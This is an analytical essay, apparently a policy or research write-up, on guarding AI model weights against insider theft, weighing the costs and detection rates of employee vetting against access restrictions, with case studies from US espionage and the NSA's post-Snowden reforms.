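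Commercial monitoring is the nearest substitute. Companies that sell it told Luckey and colleagues in about 2017 that they charged $0.20 to $5 per employee per month, depending on the size of the workforce and the package. For 1,000 people, that comes to $2,400 to $60,000 a year. They charged roughly $15 to $30 more for an in-depth report on someone whose records had triggered an alert. Customers could choose which records to monitor, how to weight each kind of event and whether the vendor's analysts would watch the results. Prices have probably risen since.

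DCSA's fee, by contrast, also covers an FBI name check and enrolment in Rap Back. A $30 report is almost certainly only a compilation of records, since an in-depth interview alone costs the government $1,139. To have someone ask an engineer about his sudden debts, a developer has to employ an interviewer or hire a private investigator.

This is also why the cost of following RAND's advice to screen staff with sensitive access every six months could vary widely. If "extensive screening" meant something like a Top Secret reinvestigation, it would cost $6,460 per person per year at DCSA's price, or $646,000 for 100 people. If it meant reading a new commercial report twice a year, it would cost at most $60 per person.

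### Legal limits on repeated checks

American employers may run background checks on current staff, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets conditions when an outside firm supplies the report. The employer must first tell the employee in writing that it intends to get a report, and must obtain written permission. One form can cover later checks if it makes that clear, although some states have stricter rules. Before acting against an employee because of a report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the employee's rights, so that the employee can dispute mistakes.

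That procedure protects honest employees, but it also warns dishonest ones. An engineer who learns that his employer has seen his debts may decide to copy the weights while he still can. The act relaxes the rules for investigations of suspected misconduct, but not for inquiries into someone's creditworthiness. A developer can lessen the danger by using access restrictions to ensure that anyone under review already can't copy the weights alone.

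State law can make some alerts hard to use. California, where several leading developers are based, generally forbids employers to base decisions on an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, though they may ask about a case awaiting trial. It also restricts employers' use of credit reports, but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover most people who handle weights. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from routine lie-detector tests, so a laboratory can't regularly polygraph staff throughout their careers, as some intelligence agencies do. In Britain and the European Union, companies may process criminal-record data only where the law specifically authorises it, so a developer with offices in London or Paris might have to run a weaker programme there.

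Developers' public commitments reveal little about how often they check staff or what they spend on it. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for its most capable models. The amendment excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats covered by the security standard Anthropic adopted that month. Any vetting it did at the time to guard against such insiders was therefore outside the published standard.

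### Foreign researchers and the cost of resignations

Many researchers at American AI laboratories are foreign nationals, and record checks work least well on them. An engineer who moved to California last year has a short American credit history and probably no American court record, whatever his record elsewhere. DCSA charges $990 more when an investigation requires coverage abroad. A private firm may be unable to get some foreign records at any price.

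Checking foreign staff more often, or giving only citizens access to the weights, carries legal risk. Federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin, and it restricts employers' preference for citizens in hiring unless a law or government contract requires it. Checking everyone with the same access in the same way is safer. A developer can then limit how many people have to undergo the checks mainly by keeping the access list short.

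Even a fair programme may drive people away. Some foreign researchers have relatives in countries whose governments most concern investigators, and they may expect any alert to count more heavily against them than against a colleague. They can also find work at a university, at a rival or in another country. It is unclear how many would leave. Government employees are a poor guide because people who apply for cleared jobs have already accepted intrusive checks, and many of them would need a clearance at their next job too.

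Even a few extra resignations would add substantially to the cost of vetting. Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 staff buys commercial monitoring for $60,000 a year and employs four people, at $250,000 each, to review alerts, conduct interviews and handle disputes. If it also uses the five-yearly questionnaire and suspends people at the rate assumed earlier, the programme costs $1.3 million to $1.6 million a year, or $1,300 to $1,600 per person. The $2,000 in the earlier example therefore seems reasonable for a private developer, though it is far above DCSA's fee. If replacing a researcher costs a year of her pay and benefits, or $500,000, two extra resignations a year would cost as much as the four-person team.

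A laboratory that vetted only 50 people would pay at most $3,000 a year for monitoring and expect two or three actionable alerts, but it would need someone to handle the alerts. One specialist at $250,000 a year would cost $5,000 per person vetted, unless she spent most of her time on other security work.

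## What vetting has detected and what it has missed

Vetting reduces expected loss mainly through d, the formula's term for the chance that vetting removes a would-be thief before the theft. Nobody has measured d, but researchers have counted how often checks turn up troubling information about employees, such as unpaid debts or unreported arrests. These counts are at best indirect evidence about d, because most people with debts never steal and some thieves have clean records. Almost all the counts also come from the US government, whose staff and legal powers differ from those of a private laboratory.

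### What a full reinvestigation finds

The most detailed studies come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. In 2001 a team of six experienced investigators and adjudicators read 4,721 files from reinvestigations of people with Top Secret clearances at four agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department. They recorded which sources had produced information that might be relevant to a current security concern.

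Kramer, Crawford and Richmond (2005), in *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*, report that the security questionnaire, the interview with the employee and the credit report together identified 87 to 95 percent of the files in which any source had raised a relevant issue. They also identified 92 to 100 percent of the cases in which the agency later took administrative action.

These are percentages of the problems that the full investigation found, so they exclude any problem an employee hid from the interviewer, his references and the credit bureau. The study can therefore rank the sources, but it can't show what share of all problems a reinvestigation catches.

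PERSEREC used the ranking to design a cheaper reinvestigation in two phases. Investigators begin with the three productive sources and several others, including police records, employers and former spouses. They interview references and neighbours and check residence records only if the first phase raises an issue. The Defense Security Service, which then carried out the Pentagon's investigations, used this method for 15,668 reinvestigations in fiscal 2003 and stopped after the first phase in 85 percent of them.

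To see what the shortcut missed, the service took a random sample of 391 cases that it had closed after the first phase, reopened them and carried out the skipped checks. In 387 cases they added nothing relevant. In the other four:

- references reported a marriage to a British citizen;
- a neighbour thought the employee might be behind on some bills, perhaps because of a mix-up with the mail;
- a reference said the employee spent a lot of money;
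- a reference had heard that the employee attended an alcohol programme while stationed in Japan.

Two evaluators, each with about 30 years in counterintelligence, considered all four of limited significance. That seems fair, although heavy spending was also the most visible sign that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was selling secrets.

Four misses in 391 is about 1 percent. At that rate, all 13,327 cases that stopped after the first phase would include about 136 misses, although the small sample is compatible with anything from about 40 to 350. The true rate may be somewhat higher than 1 percent, because the sample came from cases that closed in the first six months of the trial, and quick cases are probably simpler than average.

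Kramer and colleagues estimated that phasing reinvestigations saved 22 percent of the resources. In older cost data, interviews with references and neighbours made up 42 percent of the cost of a reinvestigation. A later rule change had cut the average number of these interviews from 3.8 to 2.4, so Kramer and colleagues scaled the 42 percent down to 26 percent, then multiplied it by 85 percent, the share of cases that skipped the second phase. But fewer interviews also reduce the total cost of a reinvestigation. With that adjustment, interviews make up about 31 percent of the new total and the saving is about 27 percent, so phasing probably saved slightly more than the original estimate.

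The trial also showed how much the decision to extend a case depends on judgement. The evaluators would have extended 21 of the 391 cases that the service closed early, which would have caught three of the four misses. They also reviewed 214 cases that the service had extended and thought 42 of them (20 percent) didn't warrant it. The report describes ten of those 42. Four involved relatives abroad, in countries such as Hungary and South Korea, whom the evaluators did not consider a concern. In one of the four, investigators had also found a record of an assault arrest in Arizona that was clearly someone else's.

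A private laboratory can gather the three most productive sources itself: a questionnaire, staff interviews and, with employees' consent and within state law, credit reports. It can skip interviewing neighbours. But the questionnaire and interviews depend on the employee's honesty. Lying on a federal security form is a crime, while lying to a private employer usually risks only the job, so these two sources would probably reveal less in a laboratory.

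The people in the sample of 391 also differ from a laboratory's staff, as 74 percent were military personnel and 96 percent were US-born citizens. A laboratory with many foreign researchers would have far more cases like the four involving relatives abroad, where even experienced investigators disagree about whether there is anything to investigate.

None of this work followed people to see who later stole something, which is a larger gap. If one person in 1,000 were a spy, a random sample of 391 people would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no spies. So although the trial is good evidence that interviewing neighbours adds little to a credit report, it provides almost no evidence about how well either method detects thieves.

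### What automated checks add

The government tested automated record checks in several pilots before it adopted continuous vetting. In a 2012 pilot, the automated checks caught 35 cases that the traditional investigation missed, but missed 23 that the investigation caught.

The two numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. By the same logic, if the two methods work independently, the number of cases both missed is about 35 × 23 divided by the number both caught. An overlap of 100 cases would mean about 8 were missed, and an overlap of 20 would mean about 40 were.

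It is doubtful that the two methods' misses are independent. Someone who pays his bills, avoids arrest and lies well, as a trained spy does, is hard for either method to catch, so the real number of misses is probably higher than the formula gives.

An Army pilot program from about the same time tested automated checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. According to the White House budget office's 2014 review of vetting, 21.7 percent of them had unreported derogatory information that had arisen since their last investigation. For about 3 percent of everyone checked, the information was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke a clearance. These rates are high partly because a first check picks up everything that has accumulated over several years. A laboratory that starts monitoring an existing workforce should expect a similarly high rate at first and a lower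 one afterward.

The settled rate is much lower. The Performance Accountability Council reported 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people for the last quarter of 2025, or about 4.5 per 100 a year. Its report for April to June 2026 includes no newer figure.

Reinvestigations found problems at a rate similar to that of continuous vetting. In the first phase of the two-phase trial, 15 percent of reinvestigations raised an issue, compared with 23 percent in earlier Defense Department research. Spread over five years, those shares come to between 3 and 4.6 people per 100 each year. The comparison is loose because the continuous vetting figure counts alerts rather than people, and because the reinvestigations included problems that employees had reported themselves. Still, the similar rates suggest that continuous vetting mainly finds problems sooner and does not necessarily find more of them.

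DCSA estimates that problems now come to light three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The first figure is plausible. If problems arise evenly over the review cycle, an instant alert would come an average of two and a half years before a five-yearly review, or three years before a six-yearly one. The second figure is harder to explain, because an instant alert would come an average of only five years before a ten-yearly review. Perhaps many of the old reviews ran late.

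The alert rate has been unstable. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* charts the number of alerts each quarter without printing the values. The job-board article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* measured the bars in an earlier edition and estimated about 125,000 actionable alerts for July to September 2025 and 50,000 for the following quarter. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) puts the number of people in continuous vetting at about 4.18 million, so the rates were about 3.0 and 1.2 alerts per 100 people. The second rate is close to the official 1.13, which suggests that the article read the chart correctly.

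Better behavior by federal workers is very unlikely to explain the whole 60 percent drop between September and October. The government shutdown that autumn may have slowed the work, but the count stayed near 53,000 in the next quarter. The council gives no explanation. The rate evidently depends on how DCSA runs its system as well as on what employees do, so a private firm with other data sources and thresholds could see a very different rate.

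A laboratory would also lack some of the sources, such as Rap Back, the FBI's arrest-notification service. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reported that Rap Back produced 2,232 alerts during part of 2024 among more than 602,000 people enrolled, or fewer than four per 1,000. Without it, a laboratory would still see many of the debts and court cases, but it could miss an arrest in a county that its monitoring firm doesn't cover.

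By Jamison's account, the Department of Homeland Security classed 2 percent of its alerts as high-risk. That came to about 10,000 alerts in one quarter, too many for each to have identified a spy. Luckey and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the effectiveness of continuous evaluation was still unclear because most programmes had published no results. The government has since published a good deal about how many alerts it handles, but not how many of them exposed a spy or a thief.

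### Spies and leakers who passed their reviews

Reviews failed to expose the insiders in four of the most damaging American cases, all of whom held high clearances.

| Person and employer | Active | Reviews passed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 1985–1994 | Lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 | Investigators hunting a spy matched his bank deposits to meetings with a Soviet diplomat |
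| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1979–2001, with breaks | Background reinvestigation; the FBI never gave him a lie-detector test | The FBI bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985–2001 | Lie-detector test in 1994 | Investigators matched her to intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent |
| Edward Snowden, contractor at the National Security Agency | 2012–2013 | Top Secret reinvestigation in 2011 | He named himself after giving documents to journalists |

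Each review failed for a different reason. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and colleagues knew he lived beyond his salary, but the CIA accepted his explanation that his wife's family was rich. Montes spied out of sympathy for Cuba and took almost no money, so her finances did not expose her. She was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her.

Snowden's case is closest to a theft of model weights, because he copied a large number of files over several months and then left. The government later judged his 2011 reinvestigation, done by a private contractor, inadequate. But he didn't start taking documents in bulk until 2012, so even a thorough reinvestigation might have found nothing, and his next one wasn't due until 2016.

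It would be a mistake to judge vetting by these famous failures alone. If a reinvestigation led an agency to dismiss a heavily indebted clerk who would have sold secrets two years later, nobody would know it had prevented espionage. PERSEREC's database of espionage by Americans has a similar limitation. It covers 209 people between 1947 and 2015, but includes only identified spies.

With that caveat, the database is the best record of how spies are discovered. *How Spies Are Caught*, a guide that grew out of PERSEREC's research, lists four main routes: sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring such as surveillance of embassies, tips from friends or spouses, and the spy's own mistakes. Scheduled reinvestigation isn't among them. About half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage were exposed by sources inside the foreign service.

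An AI developer has few of these advantages. It can't recruit a source inside a foreign intelligence service or watch an embassy. It can receive tips from colleagues and the government, and it can use a thief's mistakes if its systems record them. So the way the government caught its spies gives a developer little reason to rely on repeated background checks, and the developer has no easy substitute for the methods that did work.

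### One thief among a thousand

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of thieves in the workforce, is low. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is planning a theft, and that a check flags half of all thieves and 2 percent of honest people. In a workforce of 2,000, it will on average flag one of the two thieves and about 40 honest employees, so roughly one flagged person in 41 is a thief.

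One in 1,000 is also a pessimistic base rate. The hypothetical developer in the earlier examples faced one attempt per 10,000 people a year. At that rate, only about one in 400 flagged people would be a thief, and a laboratory with 1,000 staff could run the check for 20 years before it flagged a thief.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a similar case for lie-detector tests, with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research supported. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, it would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Eight of the spies would pass if it were set so that only about 40 people failed.

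The odds that a flagged employee is a thief depend on both the base rate and the quality of the check. In the first example, a thief is 25 times as likely to be flagged as an honest person (50 percent against 2 percent). Before the check, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 25, to about 1 to 40. If thieves were no more likely to be flagged than anyone else, a flag would leave the odds unchanged and be worthless, however many alerts the system produced.

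None of the government's statistics include that multiplier. The rate of 1.13 alerts per 100 people comes from a workforce that is almost entirely honest, and nobody has published the rate for people who went on to steal. Without that second rate, the same alert count could come from a useful system or from one that only finds people who fall behind on their bills.

A check that raises false alarms can still be useful, because a flag can lead to a closer look instead of a firing. Suppose the laboratory interviews all 20 or so people flagged, and the interviews clear 95 percent of the honest ones and 20 percent of the thieves. On average, one honest person and 0.4 thieves would remain under suspicion, so a little under a third of those remaining would be thieves. At the government's price for an in-depth interview, interviewing them all would cost only about $23,000.

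Both stages of this scheme may fail for the same people. Ames had a cover story ready for anyone who asked about his money, and a recruiter would help an engineer prepare one. If the thieves whom the first stage flags are also good at interviews, the second stage might clear most of them along with the honest staff.

A short access list makes false alarms easier to handle, though it does not change the odds. Among 50 people, the same check would raise about one false alarm, which a manager who knows the person can look into properly. When there are 20 cases, reviewers tend to treat them as routine. The DCSA backlog of alerts awaiting investigation is an extreme example of having too many cases to review.

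### Sixty days in a five-year cycle

A check also has to happen at the right time. If an engineer decides to copy the weights and needs 60 days to prepare, a review held once every five years has about a 3 percent chance (60 out of 1,826 days) of falling within that period. The chance of catching the engineer in time is even lower, because a review that takes 60 days to complete would nearly always finish after the theft.

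Screening people with sensitive access every six months, as RAND recommends, raises the chance that a screening falls within the 60 days to about a third. Continuous vetting covers the whole 60 days, but it can raise an alert only if the thief does something that appears in a record. At the government's average rate, an employee has a 0.7 percent chance of generating an actionable alert in any 60 days. If a would-be thief is ten times as likely as others to generate one, the chance is only about 7 percent. Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review an alert, and allowing for that delay lowers the chance that an alert is raised and reviewed within the 60 days to about 6 percent.

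Periodic reinvestigation is less useful to a laboratory than to the government. Ames spied for nine years, so a review every five years was certain to fall within that period. It failed because nobody drew the right conclusion. If the CIA had caught him in his second year, it would have protected most of the secrets he went on to betray. But a thief who copies a model's weights does nearly all of the damage at once, so catching him a year later protects only the models developed after the theft.

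Continuous vetting has the clearest advantage over periodic review when warning signs appear long before the plan to steal. Debts and grievances can build up for years. If a thief's money trouble shows on a credit report two years before the theft, a review every five years has a 40 percent chance of detecting it in time, while continuous monitoring would almost certainly detect it.

It also allows a rough guess at d. Assume that half of thieves have a visible problem two years ahead, and that the laboratory removes access from half of the people in whom it sees such a problem. Five-yearly reviews would stop 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of thieves, and continuous monitoring would stop 25 percent. The 20 percent in the earlier example lies between the two. But at 45 alerts a year among 1,000 staff, the laboratory would also remove access from about 22 people a year, nearly all of them honest.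 A developer unwilling to do that would have a lower d.

Either figure could be much too high. If most serious thieves resemble Montes, who had a clean record and a political motive, few will have a problem that shows up in the records. If that share is one in ten instead of one in two, continuous monitoring stops 5 percent of thieves.

### Deterrence, early help and leads

Defenders of vetting can accept all of this and still argue that the number of thieves caught is the wrong measure. People who know their employer will look into their finances may decide not to take a bribe, and people with something to hide may not apply. In the formula, these effects lower q but do not change d.

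A small amount of deterrence would justify the cost of vetting. In the earlier example, the imaginary developer faced an expected loss of $50 million a year and paid $2 million for vetting. If vetting caught nobody but deterred one would-be thief in 25, it would break even. With access restrictions already in place, the expected loss is $10 million, so vetting would have to deter one in five.

There is no good estimate of the deterrent effect, because a theft that someone decided against leaves no trace. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime and concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Going by the figures above, a background check has only a small chance of catching a thief in time. Vetting can still deter people who overestimate that chance, and most staff have no way of knowing how little a credit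 check reveals.

A record check may deter an engineer from running up debts or spending a bribe conspicuously, but it gives a careful person with a clean record little reason not to copy a file. A fixed schedule can also give a thief a safe period, since someone who has just passed a five-yearly review knows the next one is years away. Continuous vetting removes that period, which is an advantage over periodic reinvestigation even if it catches few thieves.

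Helping staff who are in trouble is a more convincing purpose, because it doesn't require anyone to tell thieves from honest people. Ames said he first approached the Soviet embassy because of debts, while he was going through a divorce. A loan or a sympathetic manager might have made a difference, though he had other motives too. Most alerts concern the ordinary troubles of honest employees, who would also benefit from help, so the 20 false alarms in the base-rate example would no longer be wasted.

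But employees know that the office offering help can often take away their access. In the two-phase trial, the evaluators listed counselling for depression and a prescription for Prozac among the issues that should have triggered a fuller investigation. Another employee had described his counselling as marital, while a reference said it was for depression. If people expect treatment to count against them, some will hide it or go without, and the employer will lose the early warning. A private laboratory has more freedom than the government in how it responds to such disclosures. For example, it could promise employees who report a debt financial advice and a temporary change of duties on full pay.

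Vetting files can also help an investigation that starts for another reason. When the CIA's spy-hunters looked closely at Ames, his bank records exposed him. A colleague reported suspicions about Montes in 1996, but the investigator who interviewed Montes found nothing he could act on. He remembered her four years later, when he heard what the FBI was looking for. In both cases, weak information about a person became strong evidence once investigators combined it with information from outside the vetting system.

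In the base-rate example, a flag from the background check raised the odds that an employee was a thief from 1:999 to about 1:40. Suppose the developer's systems also flag unusual data transfers, and this flag is also 25 times as likely for a thief as for an honest employee. If the two flags are unrelated among honest employees, someone with both has odds of about 25:40, or a 38 percent chance of being a thief, which is enough to justify suspending their access at once.

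The second flag, a warning that someone is moving data out of the protected systems, has to come before the copy is complete. The developer can get this warning in time only if it records who makes these transfers and slows them enough for someone to react. A laboratory that vets its staff but lets hundreds of researchers copy weights freely between machines has no such warning to combine with its vetting alerts.

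## How access restrictions reduce theft, and how well they have worked

Access restrictions mainly lower N, the number of people with access to the weights, and s, the chance that an attempted theft succeeds. They can stop a thief with a clean record, but only if they apply at all times and everywhere the weights are.

### Fewer people with standing access

Standing access is permission that is always active. Withdrawing it lowers N, and most staff can work without it. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require the freedom to read all of its weights. A researcher can send inputs to a server and receive results through an interface that resists copying, while the weights stay on the server. This prevents theft by anyone whose job doesn't require a copy. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called limiting the number of trusted people the best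 defence an organisation has.

When a developer counts the people on its access list, it has to include administrators and anyone else who could add themselves. In the earlier example with 950 researchers and 50 administrators, the administrators accounted for almost half of the risk. The other restrictions matter mostly for people who, like administrators, have to keep their access.

### Access by request, with a second person's approval

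A developer can end standing access to the weights and require employees to request access each time. Anthropic describes its system for this in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its account of the stricter safeguards it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

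Suppose 100 engineers each need the weights for two four-hour sessions a week. With standing access, all 100 can reach the weights at any moment, but if they get access only on request, about five can on average, because eight hours is less than 5 percent of a week. An outsider who steals one engineer's password then usually can't use it to reach the weights.

The time limit does much less against a dishonest engineer because he can choose when to ask for access, so N is still 100 in his case. But he has to state a reason and leave a dated record, which may deter him. If the permission covers only one model, it also lowers D, the damage, because he can't take the others.

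The second person's approval lowers s. If approvers refuse four out of five unjustified requests, s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the value used in the earlier example for a whole package of restrictions. Approvers probably would not stay that alert. The 100 engineers would make 10,400 requests a year. At one attempted theft per 10,000 people a year, they would make one dishonest request a century, or about one in a million. Someone who has never seen a bad request will probably start approving them by reflex. If a developer gives its engineers good tools for working without the weights, they will make fewer requests, and approvers can read each one properly.

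Two-party authorization fails if the approver is part of the theft, and an intelligence service that can recruit one engineer may be able to recruit two. A developer can make collusion harder by having the system pick the approver at random. With 20 possible approvers, a single accomplice has a one-in-20 chance of receiving any given request.

The people who maintain the approval system also need oversight. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights, and a cryptographic signature on each change.

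### Egress limits and the time they buy

Copying a 1,000-gigabyte model out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. Under a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days. The limit lowers s because it gives the people and software monitoring the network more time to notice the transfer and block it.

Even weak monitoring becomes useful over that much time. If it has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, a one-day copy goes undetected 99 percent of the time, and a 200-day copy only 13 percent of the time. If the daily chance is 2 percent, the 200-day copy goes undetected about 2 percent of the time.

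The delay also lowers D slightly. If the cost of training a comparable model keeps falling fourfold a year, it will more than halve before the copy is complete.

These figures are optimistic because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that each day brings an independent chance of detection, but monitoring that misses a transfer on the first day may miss it every other day for the same reason. The second is that the thief needs the whole model. If a tenth is enough, as RAND warns it may be, the thief could move the 100 gigabytes out in only 20 days and would escape notice 82 percent of the time. The developer would have to cut its limit to half a gigabyte a day to bring that back down to 13 percent. RAND's benchmark for stopping state-sponsored groups, 5 percent of the weights' size per year, is about 36 times as strict as the original limit in this example.

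A single low cap can't cover the servers that answer customers. A service that sends 100 million replies a day at two kilobytes each sends 200 gigabytes a day, 40 times the limit. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online, which restricts how far a developer can isolate them. Egress limits therefore suit storage and research servers best, and the developer has to check customer traffic by other means. These limits apply only to networks, so the buildings that hold the servers also need physical security.

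### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and an administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the chip sends it a signed statement showing that it is running an approved version of the software.

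This lowers s for administrators, who would keep their access even if the list were shortened. In the example with 50 administrators, each would succeed in 90 percent of attempts. If encrypted hardware cut that to 10 percent, the total risk would fall by 43 percent, even with all 950 researchers still on the list. If the developer also took the researchers off the list, the combined reduction would be 95 percent.

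Encrypted hardware does not prevent theft by the people who approve the software and control the keys, so a developer still needs two-party authorization for their actions. It also does little to prevent theft by researchers who need to work with the weights directly.

In May 2024, OpenAI listed this technology first among six security measures that it urged the industry to develop, so it evidently considered the work unfinished. Anthropic does not mention it among the measures in its 2025 report.

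### Ideas in people's heads

None of these restrictions prevents staff from taking ideas with them. RAND notes that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, and that an engineer can memorize the architecture.

The loss can be large. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and worried about careless remarks at conferences as well as deliberate theft.

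A thief who can't copy the weights may steal the ideas behind them instead. The developer still benefits, because the thief then has to pay to train a model. Protecting the weights also protects some of the ideas because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, access to a model's weights can reveal how its developer improved it.

### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to impose several of these restrictions on a large technical workforce, and outside auditors checked the result. Edward Snowden had been one of about 1,000 system administrators who ran the agency's networks, according to The Fiscal Times. Between August 2012 and May 2013, he took about 1.5 million documents. Rappler reported that Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, said no red flags had gone up. The copying lasted about nine months, longer than the 200 days in the egress example,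 so slowing a theft does not make it easier to stop unless someone is monitoring for it.

In July 2013 Alexander announced a rule requiring two administrators to work together when they accessed key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). The NSA also locked its server rooms and required people to enter them in pairs. Alexander warned that the change would take time because about 15,000 sites needed fixing. Schneier recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the Navy had put its encryption keys under two-person control in response to an earlier spy, Navy warrant officer John Walker, who sold keys to the Soviet Union.

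In August 2013 Alexander went further and said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over several years, as a cloud system took over moving and storing sensitive data. Based on The Fiscal Times' figure, that would have left about 100.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported on the NSA's reforms in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was originally classified, and the public version is heavily redacted. The NSA had drawn up 40 reforms and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors chose seven they considered especially important for controlling insiders and visited four sites.

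| Reform | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Effective | The new model and the policy behind it were in place |
| Count the system administrators and withdraw access they didn't need | Effective | The agency did both |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
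| Add a second authentication step for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk users still lacked it |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective | The technology was not fully in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number kept rising after an initial purge |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose over the following year |

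The NSA failed to make the cuts partly because it did not know how many people it had started with. Officials had tracked privileged users, meaning those with more access than normal work requires, in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency made everyone in this second group reapply, treated the number of applications as a reduction from its earlier guess, and then approved more people.

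FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press summary of the audit, says the NSA "culled" its system administrators. This is compatible with the table, because system administrators are only some of the agency's privileged users. But the numbers are blacked out in the published text, so readers cannot tell whether the agency came close to 90 percent.

The NSA told the auditors that it had acted urgently after the leak, that nothing could eliminate insider risk entirely, and that it considered its progress "a good news story". The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk but stood by its findings. Officials had been more concerned with taking action than with working out which risks mattered most, and they did not finish assessing those risks until April 2016. The auditors checked whether the reforms were in place but did not estimate how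 much theft they prevented, so the audit gives no value for s.

Restricting access is in some ways easier for an AI developer than it was for the NSA. A developer can gather its weights on a few servers, while the NSA had thousands of sites and millions of documents that analysts needed to read. A cap on outgoing data also protects weights far better than documents, because a small fragment of a model's weights is useless, while a single stolen document can do serious harm. But the NSA's access lists grew despite orders from its director and pressure from Congress, because people kept needing access to do their work. A developer that is hiring quickly would face the same demand for access with less oversight.

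### What AI developers say they have built

The NSA's claim to have finished 34 of 40 reforms is a good reason to be cautious about any organisation's reports on its own security. This caution applies to AI developers, because most public knowledge of their access restrictions comes from them.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In its 2023 post *Frontier model security*, it said it was implementing two-party controls. By May 2025 it had added more than 100 security controls, including the request system described above and a first version of egress limits. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it called those limits "preliminary" and said it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

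Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its May 2025 security standard, and this category is broader than its name suggests. It includes any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be able to stop an engineer who uses the two-party system, although the system probably makes theft harder for that engineer.

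Progress since then has been mixed. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October 2026 it reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

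Anthropic keeps parts of the roadmap from the public, in part to avoid informing attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. This is reasonable because staff have to carry out the plan, but it means that restrictions aimed at insiders have to work even against people who know their details.

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about its research systems. Access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, sensitive permissions could expire automatically, and the network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened these rules, blocking internet connections by default and keeping some technology on offline computers.

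Outsiders have tested some of these restrictions, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the results. Anthropic says that auditors who reviewed its early design made important suggestions, and that it hires specialists to attack its systems. OpenAI says that an outside security firm tested its research environment. Anthropic also holds several standard security certifications, which show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not that it could stop an engineer from copying a model.

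Independent reviewers can be critical when developers let them publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. There seems to be no comparable public review of Anthropic's weight security.

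*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post written without inside access, argues that Anthropic's security standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which must include any at the cloud companies whose machines Anthropic uses. The post expresses doubt that Anthropic can provide this protection. Anthropic does require partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. But a developer has little power to check another company's administrators, and encrypted hardware would help most in this situation.

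### Outsiders with stolen logins and AI agents

Access restrictions also protect against outsiders who steal an employee's login, because the thief faces the same expired permissions, second approver and egress limit as the employee. One reason Anthropic gives for two-party control is that it makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. Vetting can't prevent this kind of theft, because the employee whose login was stolen is honest.

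Outsiders can also gain access through other companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog series, describes a reported incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's limited-release model Mythos Preview. The group used the model but, as far as is known, did not take its weights. More checks on Anthropic's own staff would not have prevented the incident.

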